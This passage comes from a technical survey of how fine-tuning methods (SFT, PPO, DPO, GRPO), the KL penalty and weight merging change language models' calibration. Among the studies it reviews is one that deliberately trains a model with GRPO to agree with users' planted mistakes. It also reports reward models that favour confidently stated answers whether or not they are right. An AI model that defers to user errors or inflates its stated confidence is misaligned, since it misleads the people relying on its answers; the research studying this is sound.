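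Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca harms calibration more than OpenAssistant does because its examples are too similar. When they plotted numerical representations of the responses' meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. They admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition, and they did not test it by varying the diversity of one data set.

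Text from a chat model may also be more predictable than text written by people. Suppose the model that generated the Alpaca data continues a certain phrase with the same word 90% of the time, and human writers do so 60% of the time. A model that learns Alpaca's frequencies perfectly will be overconfident in that word by 0.30 on human text. The overconfidence would come from the difference between the training and test data, not from a failure of the cross-entropy loss. Either explanation would help explain the conflicting results on SFT in released models, since the harm would depend on what the examples contain and how often the model sees them.

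LoRA's advantage in calibration may come simply from changing the model less. The two methods followed different public recipes, with a learning rate of 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and 0.0003 for LoRA. The experiment doesn't show whether a LoRA model and a fully tuned model would still differ in calibration if both had learned the same amount from the examples.

### Why PPO seemed harmless

Zhu and colleagues then applied PPO to the Alpaca-tuned model after its third epoch. They trained the reward model on GPT-4's rankings of responses to Alpaca's instructions from three models, including GPT-4 itself. Three epochs of PPO produced no significant rise in ECE on any of the three tests, and the later epochs were no worse than the first. They conclude that RLHF might not further harm the calibration of an already instruction-tuned model.

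The evidence that PPO harms calibration less than SFT is weaker than it looks, mainly because the PPO runs used LoRA, which the paper's own SFT runs had shown nearly stops calibration from getting worse. A fair comparison would use LoRA for both or full fine-tuning for both. The paper also doesn't report the KL coefficient, the KL divergence or the gain in reward, so we can't rule out that PPO barely changed the model.

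PPO's effect on calibration also depends on the model it starts from. Here that model was already instruction-tuned, and instruction tuning may have produced some of the sharpening that PPO would have caused in a base model. The experiment didn't include PPO applied directly to LLaMA-7B, so it can't separate the effect of PPO from the effect of applying it after instruction tuning. An overconfident model's ECE also can't exceed its error rate, but that limit probably didn't matter on MMLU, where LLaMA-7B answers only about a third of the questions correctly.

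In Alpaca-Farm, the similar Llama 7B model that He and colleagues tested, confidence in option letters rose during PPO as well as SFT, which is a reason to doubt that PPO is harmless. The two training recipes differ in more than one respect, so the comparison doesn't show why PPO had an effect in only one of them. Zhu and colleagues have good evidence that SFT can damage calibration, but only weak evidence that PPO cannot.

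### Stated confidence after PPO and DPO

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured models' stated confidence by asking each model to answer a question and then rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The six question sets covered school mathematics (GSM8K), school science (SciQ), common sense (CommonsenseQA), misconceptions (TruthfulQA), counting objects, and four professional subjects from MMLU. The models answered immediately in one test and after step-by-step reasoning in another.

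For PPO, Leng and colleagues started from SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and trained for one epoch on about 20,000 prompts. For DPO, they used checkpoints released by other developers and the SFT models those checkpoints were trained from. They did not test the base models, so the study shows only what happened after SFT.

They write that PPO worsened calibration, with a higher ECE and a lower AUROC. But in their results for Llama 3 8B, ECE was lower after PPO than in the SFT model in nine of the 12 comparisons, and its average fell from 0.387 to 0.355. AUROC rose in six comparisons and fell in six, and its average stayed at about 0.56, only a little better than chance.

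However, PPO made the model more confident. When every bin is overconfident, adding ECE to accuracy gives an estimate of mean confidence. By this estimate, mean stated confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, by about 0.01 on average. Accuracy rose by 0.04, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. The charts of confidence before and after PPO also show the rise in confidence, since the SFT model's scores were more varied and the PPO model's clustered near the top of the scale.

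When the SFT model had to answer GSM8K problems without any working, it was right 12% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 0.98. It was therefore already overconfident before PPO, which had little room to raise that average and brought it to 0.99.

### Do reward models prefer confident responses?

Leng and colleagues suspected that training with a reward model leads a language model to state high confidence. They tested this on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They added an instruction explaining a confidence scale and ended every response with a random score, from 0 to 3 for low confidence or from 7 to 10 for high.

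When two copies of the same response differed only in this confidence score, reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the response was the rejected one. When the preferred response had low confidence and the rejected response had high confidence, the models ranked the rejected response first much more often than they did without scores. Every reward model tested had this bias, although its strength varied. The bias was weaker without the instruction explaining the scale.

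The researchers ran the same test on DPO models, whose implied reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on how much more likely the response has become since the start of training:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Rewards calculated this way were also higher when the confidence score was high. This shows that the preference data had made confident statements relatively more likely, even though the data rarely contain numerical scores.

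The prompts in the ordinary PPO training never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model would rarely have had one to reward. A bias in the reward model therefore does not by itself explain the small rise in confidence after this training. Any effect of the bias on stated confidence must have carried over from other features of the responses, such as an assured tone.

To test the mechanism more directly, Leng and colleagues did another run with the original reward model but asked for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Llama 3 8B's average ECE was then 0.403, compared with 0.355 after ordinary PPO, and its average AUROC fell from 0.562 to 0.522. Its accuracy hardly changed, and its estimated mean confidence reached 0.99. The model had learned to give nearly every answer the top score, as one would expect when the reward model favours high scores whether or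 not the answer is right.

The same change had a much smaller effect on Mistral 7B, possibly because that run used a fifth of Llama's learning rate and five times its KL coefficient. Correcting the bias, by retraining the reward model or adjusting its scores during PPO, lowered ECE in both models. A similar correction to the DPO loss also helped.

### Training models that are already overconfident

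In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) on the same questions. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Alibaba, and trained each version for 1,600 steps on 35,000 examples from seven tasks. GRPO resembles PPO, but it samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the GRPO run is RLVR rather than RLHF.

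For the four classification tasks, the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all valid labels. The other three tasks required written answers to mathematics or trivia questions. For these, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table shows averages over all seven tasks.

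| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.782 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 0.820 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 0.806 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 0.813 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Average ECE fell under all three methods, and only DPO lowered the average AUROC, although the abstract states that both GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. Most of the drop in AUROC came from GSM8K, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. DPO raised AUROC on HellaSwag and on TriviaQA without supporting documents.

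SFT's good result is compatible with the damage that Zhu and colleagues found, because the training data differed. Xie and colleagues trained their model on correct labels for the same tasks they tested, and included examples where the model had to judge whether an answer was right. This is ordinary classifier training with a proper loss. Alpaca teaches a model how to respond to instructions, and contains nothing like the correct answer letters for MMLU questions.

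The design also made DPO likely to produce confident predictions. The preferred response was the correct label, and the rejected one was a wrong label chosen at random. For written answers, the rejected response was an empty string. Real preference data usually pair two plausible responses, and annotators often disagree about which is better.

The earlier RLVR example, with questions on which A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, also shows how DPO behaves on labels. A is the preferred response in 70% of the pairs. If the reference model gives both options the same probability, the DPO loss is lowest when

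$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}.$$

Xie and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, which makes the right-hand side 16.9 and the odds in favour of A more than 20 million to one. SFT on the same labels would aim for a probability of 0.7. In practice, DPO training stops well before its optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction. After DPO, the model's confidence averaged 1.000 on nine tenths of its HellaSwag answers, including a group of which only 73% were right.

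Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a similar difference between SFT and GRPO. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 examples of either common-sense questions or content moderation, then tested each on its training task and on a related set of questions. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and test, ECE was 0.182 before training, 0.063 after SFT and 0.133 after GRPO. Average accuracy was 0.801 before training, 0.832 after SFT and 0.860 after GRPO.

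The study calls its starting models base models, but they had probably already been through post-training. Qwen adds "Base" to the names of its pretrained releases, and the study's starting models could write out reasoning and were nearly certain of most answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.043 for the pretrained Qwen3 4B, though on different questions.

The figures from both studies, and those for Llama 3 8B, follow the same pattern. The next table gives averages before and after each run, with mean confidence again estimated as accuracy plus ECE. Some sums are off in the last digit because of rounding.

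| Run | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, PPO | 0.549 → 0.592 | 0.387 → 0.355 | 0.936 → 0.947 |
| Leng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, DPO | 0.459 → 0.546 | 0.488 → 0.423 | 0.947 → 0.969 |
| Xie and colleagues, classification tasks, GRPO | 0.820 → 0.855 | 0.165 → 0.139 | 0.984 → 0.994 |
| Xie and colleagues, classification tasks, DPO | 0.820 → 0.875 | 0.165 → 0.120 | 0.984 → 0.994 |
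| Yaldiz and colleagues, GRPO | 0.801 → 0.860 | 0.182 → 0.133 | 0.983 → 0.993 |

In every run, confidence rose by about 0.01 or 0.02 and accuracy rose by more, so ECE fell. Xie and colleagues and Yaldiz and colleagues both attribute this to better accuracy. The models became more useful, but their confidence scores became no better at indicating doubt. A lower ECE after reinforcement learning or DPO therefore isn't evidence that the training taught the model to judge its answers. The same training might well raise the ECE of a calibrated base model, whose confidence has much more room to rise.

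### Confidence after reasoning

Another complication in the comparison by Yaldiz and colleagues is that their SFT models answered immediately, while their GRPO models reasoned first. Both measurements use the probability of the final answer token, but in the GRPO models' answers, that token mostly repeats a conclusion the model has already written.

Two tests on the starting models support this account. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each training question and found that the answer token had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to almost 100% of them, depending on the model and task. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that came from a different question and led to another answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases and usually gave it an equally high probability.

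Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that GRPO can't restore calibration, because it can only reinforce responses the model already produces, and hardly any of these express doubt. That explains why the answer token's probability stays near 1, but the model's uncertainty may still appear as different conclusions in different samples. If 45 of 64 chains of reasoning lead to A and 19 lead to B, agreement among samples gives a confidence of 0.70, even if the answer token's probability is almost 1 in every sample. The study didn't measure calibration by agreement. Its results show that the answer token's probability is a poor measure of confidence after reasoning, but they don't show that GRPO removes all information about which answers are doubtful.

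### A reward for agreeing with mistakes

Rewarding a model for wrong answers might harm its calibration more than rewarding it for correct ones. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, that is, to agree with users even when they are mistaken. The training used GRPO with a reward of 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, −1 for contradicting it, and up to 0.5 more for words that express certainty. Sahoo also trained a control model with SFT on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

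On 1,000 MMLU questions, ECE for option letters was 0.097 before training, 0.099 after SFT and 0.103 after sycophancy training. None of these differences is statistically significant (for the sycophantic model, p = 0.38 against the starting model and p = 0.41 against the control). The experiment did not produce the "collapse" in the paper's title, which Sahoo thinks stronger training might cause.

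The result also doesn't show that sycophancy training doesn't harm calibration. The 95% confidence interval for each model's ECE is about 0.05 wide, so the test could detect only a fairly large effect. Sahoo reports that Qwen3-8B corrected the planted mistake in two of three sample prompts before training, and suggests that its earlier instruction tuning made it resist sycophancy. The MMLU questions also didn't include a user's mistaken claim, and a model could learn to defer to users in conversation without changing how it answers multiple-choice questions.

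After a correction fitted on 200 questions, ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the SFT model and 0.060 for the untrained model. Sahoo claims that sycophancy training left behind an error that rescaling could not remove, but the untrained model had the largest remaining error, so these results give no reason to think that sycophancy training made calibration harder to repair.

### Does DPO lose more calibration than PPO?

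There is a theoretical reason to expect PPO and DPO to be alike. Both aim to maximize the same objective, and for a reward $r$ the policy that does so satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}.$$

With the same reward and the same $\beta$, PPO and DPO have the same optimum, so if both reached it they would end with the same probabilities and calibration. In practice they don't reach it, and PPO learns from newly generated responses while DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs. We therefore can't tell from theory alone which method harms calibration more.

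A fair test of PPO against DPO would start from one SFT model, use the same preference data for both, and train until the two models had moved about equally far from the SFT model. The nearest published comparison is by Leng and colleagues, whose PPO and DPO versions of Mistral 7B both started from the SFT model OpenHermes 2.5. The table gives the ECE of the models' stated confidence when they answered without reasoning.

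| Questions | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.870 |
| SciQ | 0.095 | 0.097 | 0.085 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.163 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.331 | 0.334 | 0.291 |
| Object counting | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Professional subjects | 0.413 | 0.430 | 0.432 |
| Average | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.395 |

The averages are almost equal. The only sizeable difference is on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose from 0.570 to 0.618 with DPO and to 0.583 with PPO. When the models reasoned before answering, PPO and DPO differed by less than 0.02 on at least five of the six sets. Many of these differences could be due to chance, since each score comes from a single run with answers sampled at a temperature of 1.

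This comparison is informative but not properly matched. Leng and colleagues trained the PPO model with a reward model fitted to one collection of preferences, while another developer trained the DPO model on its own data. On Arena-Hard, a test of responses to difficult technical requests, the SFT model scored 9.2, the PPO model 10.5 and the DPO model 13.4. The DPO model therefore improved more, yet its stated confidence was no worse calibrated. All three models were also so overconfident that a difference between the methods would have been hard to see.

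The other available studies don't compare PPO with DPO directly. Xie and colleagues found a lower ECE after DPO than after GRPO, but also a lower AUROC, and their reinforcement learning used correct labels instead of preferences. DPO caused most of the calibration loss in Zephyr, but nobody has reported the calibration of a PPO model trained from the same SFT checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues saw no harm to calibration from PPO, but they didn't test DPO.

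The models trained for *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) would allow a better test, because both methods started from the same SFT model and used the same preference data. The paper compares the models on knowledge, reasoning, coding, safety and other abilities, and PPO generally scored higher. Nobody appears to have published calibration measurements for these models, so there is no direct evidence yet that DPO harms calibration more than PPO does, or less.

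## How the KL penalty, DPO's β and training length affect calibration

Developers control how far RLHF and DPO move a model mainly through β and the amount of training. In theory, a smaller β or longer DPO training makes the model more confident, whether or not its answers improve. Few experiments have varied either setting while measuring calibration. Most of their results are in the expected direction, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

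### What the KL penalty permits

RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy $\pi^*$ that reaches the maximum. Written in logarithms, it is

$$\ln \pi^*(y \mid x) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \ln Z(x),$$

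where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$:

$$E[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

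Suppose the reference model gives option A a probability of 0.70 and option B 0.30, and A is right on 70% of such questions. The reward model scores A 0.2 higher than B. The table shows the optimum for several values of β.

| β | Factor applied to the odds of A | Probability of A | Overconfidence | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.740 | 0.040 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.864 | 0.164 | 0.074 |
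| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.945 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 0.05 | 55 | 0.992 | 0.292 | 0.318 |
| Near 0 | Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.357 |

In the usual reward model, the gap is the log of the odds that a labeler prefers A, so a gap of 0.2 means that labelers choose A only 55% of the time. At β = 0.1, even this weak preference is enough to make the language model badly overconfident. If labelers had preferred B by the same amount, the language model would choose B with a confidence of 0.76, although B is right only 30% of the time.

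Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The same β can therefore permit different amounts of movement in different studies. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that reward models trained in different ways can have very different output ranges, and they did not normalize the outputs of their own reward models.

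The KL penalty has little effect on a single answer because becoming certain of it adds so little divergence. Raising the probability of A from 0.70 to 1 adds ln(1/0.70) = 0.357 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.036, while the expected reward rises by 0.06. Even if a model starts with equal probabilities on four options, becoming certain of one adds only 1.39 nats.

The KL divergence over a whole response can be much larger than this. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) describes RLHF with a sentiment classifier's score as the reward and β between 0.01 and 0.1. Part of its analysis covers only the models with a KL divergence below 5. If that figure is in nats per response, as is usual, the limit is about 14 times the divergence needed to move a probability from 0.70 to certainty. The comparison is rough, since it rests on one task unrelated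 to answering questions. But it suggests that a model could become certain of its answers without the total divergence looking unusual.

### When the reward acts like a lower temperature

One kind of reward changes the probabilities exactly as a lower temperature would. If the reward is proportional to the log-probability under the reference model, $r(x,y) = \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the optimum becomes

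$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}.$$

This is the reference model at a temperature of

$$T = \frac{\beta}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

With α = 0.15 and β = 0.1, the temperature is 0.4, and a probability of 0.70 rises to 0.89. Dividing the trained model's logits by 2.5, the value that worked for Anthropic, restores exactly 0.70. If the developer halves β and keeps the same reward, the temperature drops to 0.25, and the logits must be divided by 4. A correction fitted to one training run therefore may not work for another, even if they differ only in β.

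The equivalence is exact for single-token answers. In longer text, the optimum sharpens the probabilities of whole responses, which is not quite the same as sharpening the probabilities of each token.

Other rewards cause miscalibration that no temperature can correct. Suppose that on a second question the reference model gives A and B 0.50 each, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.3. At β = 0.1, the probability of A rises to 0.953, slightly above the 0.945 of the first question. The tuned model now gives a higher probability to an answer the reference model rated at even odds than to one the reference model favored. Changes like this lower discrimination (AUROC) as well as calibration, and they occur whenever rewards vary between questions for reasons unrelated to correctness.

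### DPO's margin and the labels

With $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

$$L = -E\left[\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta)\right], \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Here Δ is the margin, in nats. The September 2026 preprint by Huang and colleagues works out the gradient for each logit. For token $v$ at position $t$ of the preferred response, it is

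$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{w,t,v}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[v = y_{w,t}] - \pi(v \mid x, y_{w,<t})\bigr),$$

and the rejected response contributes the same expression with the opposite sign.

When both responses are single option letters, their contributions to the gradient apply to the same logits, and the terms containing π cancel. Each step raises the preferred letter's logit and lowers the rejected letter's logit by the same amount. That amount depends on the margin but not on how confident the model already is. Cross-entropy training, by contrast, stops raising a letter's logit when the letter's probability equals its frequency in the data.

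In DPO, only disagreement among the labels gives the margin a finite optimum. The earlier result for labels that favour A 70% of the time extends to any share $q$, because the expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta) = q$:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

When 90% of labels prefer the same response, the optimal DPO margin is (ln 9)/β, or about 22 nats at β = 0.1. If all the labels agree, a wider margin always lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum. The same problem arises when each pair appears only once in the data set and the model can memorize individual pairs, since no second label contradicts the first.

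The push to widen the margin Δ soon becomes small, though. At β = 0.1, the slope of the loss falls from 0.05 when Δ is 0 to 0.01 at 22 nats and 0.0007 at 50 nats. In practice, the final margin depends largely on when training stops. A smaller β raises the optimal margin but also reduces the initial slope, so it may not have its full effect in a short run.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the overconfidence of aligned models to preference collapse. By this they mean that a model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do:

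$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

If 90% of people prefer one response and the model's share for it is 0.99, the preference has collapsed.

The formula for the optimal margin shows that collapse can happen even when training works exactly as intended. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the trained model matches a 90% preference only when β = 1, and a smaller β overstates it. If the reference model already favours the preferred response 9 to 1, even β = 1 produces odds of 81 to 1.

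Xiao and colleagues argue that the habit spreads to pairs the model never saw in training, and from there to multiple-choice questions, where the model strongly favours one letter whether or not it is right. The objective alone doesn't imply the spread to multiple-choice questions. The best evidence for it is an experiment by He and colleagues, in which using DPO to train Llama 7B to choose a named word made it overconfident about law and chemistry.

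Collapse is also measured against human preferences, while overconfidence is measured against correctness. A model could match the share of people who prefer each response and still be overconfident, because that share is not the probability that the response is correct. The aligned models in the study had ECEs from 0.142 to 0.201, but these figures are for different models and alignment methods, so they don't show the effect of changing β.

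### Ten epochs of DPO

Huang and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of how training length affects calibration. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO for ten epochs on 3,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They started from Mistral's instruct model, so the run shows the effect of more preference training on a model that was already overconfident. They used the same trivia questions and measure of confidence as in the preprint's other tests. The last column again estimates mean confidence as accuracy plus ECE.

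| Epoch | Accuracy | High-confidence errors | Gap between top two logits | ECE | Estimated mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.476 | 1,630 | 3.61 | 0.282 | 0.758 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 1,745 | 3.75 | 0.301 | 0.773 |
| 3 | 0.468 | 1,890 | 3.92 | 0.324 | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.458 | 2,045 | 4.12 | 0.354 | 0.812 |
| 8 | 0.438 | 2,409 | 4.38 | 0.391 | 0.829 |
| 10 | 0.429 | 2,137 | 4.51 | 0.410 | 0.839 |

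ECE rose at every measurement, by about 0.02 per epoch early on and 0.01 per epoch at the end. The slowdown would be expected if DPO's training signal weakens as the margin grows. By the estimate in the last column, higher confidence accounts for nearly two thirds of the total rise and lower accuracy for the rest.

High-confidence errors peaked at epoch 8 and then fell by 11%, while ECE and the logit gap kept rising. The preprint doesn't explain the fall. The answers may have become longer, and extra words can lower the average token probability, as they did in Zephyr's SFT model. Another table in the preprint gives different error rates for epochs 2, 3 and 5 but has the same peak.

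Huang and colleagues blame the ever-widening margin, and tested this by repeating the run with a ceiling on βΔ, above which widening a pair's margin no longer lowers the loss. With the ceiling, accuracy stayed at 0.476 and high-confidence errors fell from 1,591 to 1,480. ECE still rose from 0.279 to 0.363, two thirds of the rise without a ceiling. Estimated mean confidence at epoch 10 was 0.839 in both runs. These figures suggest that the ceiling preserved accuracy and prevented many high-confidence errors, but did not stop average confidence from rising.

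DPO also seems to have made the model's confidence less informative. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, AUROC was 0.612 for the reference model and 0.564 after DPO. The model's internal activations may still have contained much of the missing information. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on these activations to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones, AUROC at layer 24 of 32 was 0.781 for the comparison model and 0.786 after ten epochs of DPO.

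Longer training can pose a different problem when it does improve accuracy. Xiao and colleagues consider the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. They argue that fine-tuning an aligned model on questions with known answers can restore calibration without lowering accuracy, but that further fine-tuning raises accuracy above this limit, where some miscalibration is unavoidable. That miscalibration follows from the definition of the limit, so a developer can't use the argument to determine how many epochs are safe.

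### Smaller β and training without a reference model

In separate runs, Huang and colleagues trained the same Mistral model for one epoch at three values of β. They also tried SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, with a fixed target margin between them.

| Model | Accuracy | High-confidence errors | Gap between top two logits | ECE | Estimated mean confidence |
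|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.478 | 1,615 | 3.61 | 0.357 | 0.835 |
| DPO, β = 0.20 | 0.474 | 1,595 | 3.79 | 0.370 | 0.844 |
| DPO, β = 0.10 | 0.472 | 1,630 | 3.90 | 0.377 | 0.849 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 0.468 | 1,701 | 4.07 | 0.389 | 0.857 |
| SimPO | 0.454 | 1,687 | 3.80 | 0.390 | 0.844 |

A smaller β gave a higher ECE, as the theory predicts, but cutting β to a quarter of its highest value raised ECE by only 0.019, and about a third of that increase came from lower accuracy. At the optimum, halving β would double the shift in log-odds. In these runs, each halving multiplied the logit gap's growth since the start of training by only about 1.6. The two quantities aren't strictly comparable, because the logit gap was measured on trivia questions rather than the training pairs, but the runs probably stopped well short of the optimum.

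SimPO had the highest ECE, which the preprint presents as evidence that the reference model has a stabilizing effect. But most of SimPO's increase in ECE came from lower accuracy. Its estimated mean confidence was no higher than that of DPO at β = 0.20, and its first-token entropy rose slightly, while DPO at β = 0.10 lowered it. The result is evidence that the reference model helps preserve accuracy, but only weak evidence that it restrains confidence.

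The two sets of runs give different ECE values for what appears to be the same training, one epoch of DPO at β = 0.10. The sweep gives 0.377 and the ten-epoch table gives 0.282, although both list 1,630 high-confidence errors. The difference is three quarters of the whole rise in the ten-epoch table. If the starting value of 0.357 and the final value of 0.410 are both correct, ten epochs raised ECE by only 0.053, not the 0.128 or more that the ten-epoch table implies. The direction of the changes is the same across the tables, but their sizes are not reliable.

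The preference data also affected ECE. At β = 0.10, one epoch on Anthropic's HH data, a collection of human preferences between assistant replies, gave an ECE of 0.362, compared with 0.377 for UltraFeedback. The HH pairs were harder to fit, with a peak training margin of 9.0 compared with 36.7 for UltraFeedback. The smaller margin and smaller rise in ECE are consistent with the theory, but training on HH produced more high-confidence errors (1,718, compared with 1,630 for UltraFeedback).

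When Huang and colleagues trained the Tülu 3 SFT model with DPO, high-confidence errors increased from 102 after one epoch to 132 after two. Qwen3-8B didn't follow the pattern. It showed no runaway growth, and its logit gap stayed near 2.2. They link this to Qwen's high initial entropy, but their theory predicts the most growth where the reference model is most uncertain, so the result counts against the theory. They report no ECE for the Qwen run, so it's unclear whether its calibration changed.

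### Other sweeps

*Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) reports the closest thing to an independent check. It replaces the KL divergence in DPO with other measures of distance and tracks the ECE of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH data. ECE increased during training, and stronger regularization limited the increase. HH consists of conversations with preference labels, not questions with right answers, so ECE measured on it may not reflect factual accuracy.

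The paper also proves that the difference in ECE between two models has an upper bound that depends on the divergence between them, so a model that stays close enough to a well-calibrated reference must remain well calibrated. The guarantee is useful only for small divergences. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of $K$ nats can change the probability of any answer by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. For 0.357 nats the limit is 0.42, but from 2 nats upwards it is at least 1, which no change in probability can exceed anyway.

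Nobody appears to have published a sweep of PPO's KL coefficient that measures calibration. Several studies have varied the coefficient for other purposes:

- Ouyang and colleagues judged InstructGPT by human ratings and found the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02, with poor results at both 0 and 2.
- Ivison and colleagues tried four values from 0.01 to 0.05 and scored the models on benchmarks. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance fell sharply as the coefficient shrank. A 70-billion-parameter reward model made training more robust to small values.
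- *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied it on summarization and dialogue, and plotted reward against KL divergence.

Ivison and colleagues also found that the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares chat responses, was highest at the smallest coefficient, even as mathematics scores fell. A developer who tunes the coefficient for chat ratings may therefore choose a value that allows a lot of overconfidence, and the ratings would not show it. When Ivison and colleagues trained with PPO for up to three epochs, going beyond one epoch brought no improvement and sometimes made training collapse, so long PPO runs may fail for other reasons before anyone measures their calibration.

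The DPO runs in the preprint also differed from ordinary practice. Huang and colleagues used 3,000 preference pairs and never set β below 0.05, while Ivison and colleagues settled on β = 0.01 and three epochs, with up to about 61,000 pairs for UltraFeedback. But the preprint's learning rate was ten times as high, so we can't tell which settings changed the model more.

Each setting in the preprint also seems to rest on a single training run, and chance differences between runs can be large. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* found that both reward and divergence varied widely across five repetitions of the same RLHF training with the usual method of estimating KL divergence.

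Researchers could test more values of β without training a model for each. Lee and colleagues use an earlier result that approximates the optimum for a different β by mixing the logits of the trained model and the reference model:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda} \approx \text{softmax}\bigl(\lambda f_\beta + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

In the opening example, an equal mix of the reference model (0.70) and the optimum at β = 0.1 (0.945) gives 0.864, exactly the optimum at β = 0.2. For real models the match would be less exact, because training stops before the optimum. Lee and colleagues use this approximation to adjust β during training and compare the resulting models by win rate and KL divergence. The same mixing could produce a calibration curve for many values of β from one aligned model and its reference.

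## What merging base and aligned weights shows

A base model and the instruct model made from it have the same architecture, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Linear merging averages the two. A weight with the value $\theta_{\text{base}}$ in the base model and $\theta_{\text{inst}}$ in the instruct model becomes

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{inst}}.$$

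Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the instruct model. Any value in between gives a new model without further training, so researchers can vary λ and see where calibration gets worse. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers first validated weight averaging on vision models and later applied it to language models.

Merging weights resembles mixing the two models' logits, which approximates training with a different β. Merging and mixing would be equivalent if logits changed linearly with the weights. The log-odds of an answer would then also change linearly with λ. If the base model gives an answer 0.70 and the instruct model gives it 0.99, the merges at λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would give 0.77, 0.94 and 0.986, so most of the added confidence would come early in the sweep. Real networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough expectation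 to compare with the measurements.

### Accuracy and calibration along the path

The main measurements come from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (October 2025), in which Hu, Minixhofer and Collier merged the released base and instruct versions of Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models, and of Llama 3.1 8B. They mainly used spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The choice between arc and line hardly matters. On Gemma-3 12B, the two methods gave ECEs within 0.002 of each other at every λ on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. DARE-TIES, which drops some of the weight changes at random and resolves sign conflicts, gave similar curves.

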